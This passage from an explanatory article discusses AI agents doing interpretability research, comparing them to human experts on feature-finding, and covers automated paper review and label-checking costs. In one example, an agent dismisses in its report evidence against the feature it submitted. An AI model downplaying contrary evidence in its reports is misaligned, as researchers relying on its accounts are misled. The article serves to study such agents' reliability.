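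Part of that gap may come from the design of the test. The agents could measure when a feature was active, but could not turn it up to see the effect before submitting it. The experts' choices included some features already known to work for steering. A fairer comparison would let the agents try steering with features too.

The agents' records show both good and bad scientific judgment, sometimes from the same model. When Claude Opus 5 looked for a feature for cats, it found one that responded strongly to sentences about them. It then tested the feature on "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter", as a careful researcher would. The feature responded to both because it was detecting the letters "cat", so the agent rejected it.

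In an investigation of Portuguese, the same model wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English. It then submitted a feature that had responded more strongly to the English sentence (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81). The experiment was well designed and gave the agent the evidence it needed to reject the feature. GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake with medical symptoms. Its feature responded strongly to a patient history that contained no symptoms, and the agent dismissed this as negligible in its report.

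Agents that searched more did not reliably do better. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an average of 115 test texts per task and came seventh overall, while Kimi K3 wrote 39 and came first. Agents with higher scores on a general measure of AI ability did tend to do better, with a rank correlation of 0.8. AI companies have released more capable models since the test, so the gap with human experts has probably narrowed.

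Agents can also help check research. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that examines an interpretability paper's code and data as well as its text. The system assesses whether the experiments make sense and whether the results can be reproduced and generalize. It agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed.

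Such a system could relieve the shortage where it does the most harm, because replication takes a lot of time and much of the work is routine. A journal or funder could run the system on every paper and ask a specialist to look only at the problems it found. A specialist would still have to settle disagreements, because with agreement just above 80%, the system and the human judges could differ on nearly one judgment in five.

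### What still needs expert judgment

It is hard to measure how good an agent's explanations are when nobody knows the correct answer. A natural test is to give the agent a network that people have already studied and compare its explanation with theirs. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes an agent that appeared competitive with human analyses on such a test, but a closer look revealed deeper problems with this method of evaluation. The human analysis may also be wrong. For example, an agent that reproduced the first explanation of the group-operation networks would have received full marks for an incomplete answer.

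Barez and colleagues worry about repeated errors. Ten people labeling features independently will probably make different mistakes, and some will notice the others'. But if one AI model labels a million features, it may repeat the same mistake in thousands of labels, and the results will look consistent, which makes the mistake harder to spot.

They therefore suggest checking a random sample of the labels, for example 5%. For the 131,072 features in the benchmark, that would be about 6,550 labels. At five minutes each, checking them would take one person about 14 weeks. Checking the same share of the 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet would take more than 60 researcher-years, which could occupy half the people in the 2025 count.

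A random sample of 1,000 labels is enough to estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points, whether there are 100,000 labels or 30 million, so there is no need to check a fixed percentage. One person could check the sample in about two weeks. But a sample this small would almost certainly miss a rare and dangerous error, such as a wrong label on the one feature that reveals deception. Specialists would have to look for such errors separately, starting with the features that matter most for safety.

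The tools people have invented also limit what agents can do. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which agents that could use current tools for reading a model's internals, such as activation oracles, did not clearly outperform agents that only asked the model questions. Agents can run existing methods more cheaply and more often, but this will not help much if the methods themselves add little.

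People may have to do more of the early work in deciding what a network's parts are. An AI system can search for a proof once someone has stated a theorem, and it can test a million candidate features once someone has defined what makes a feature good. Researchers have not yet agreed on that definition. AI may well help them find it, but they would have to recognize a good answer, and that takes experience that is in short supply.

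Researchers who use agents still need access to closed models. Unless public funders negotiate that access and pay for agents, automation may ease the shortage most at the companies that already employ the most specialists.
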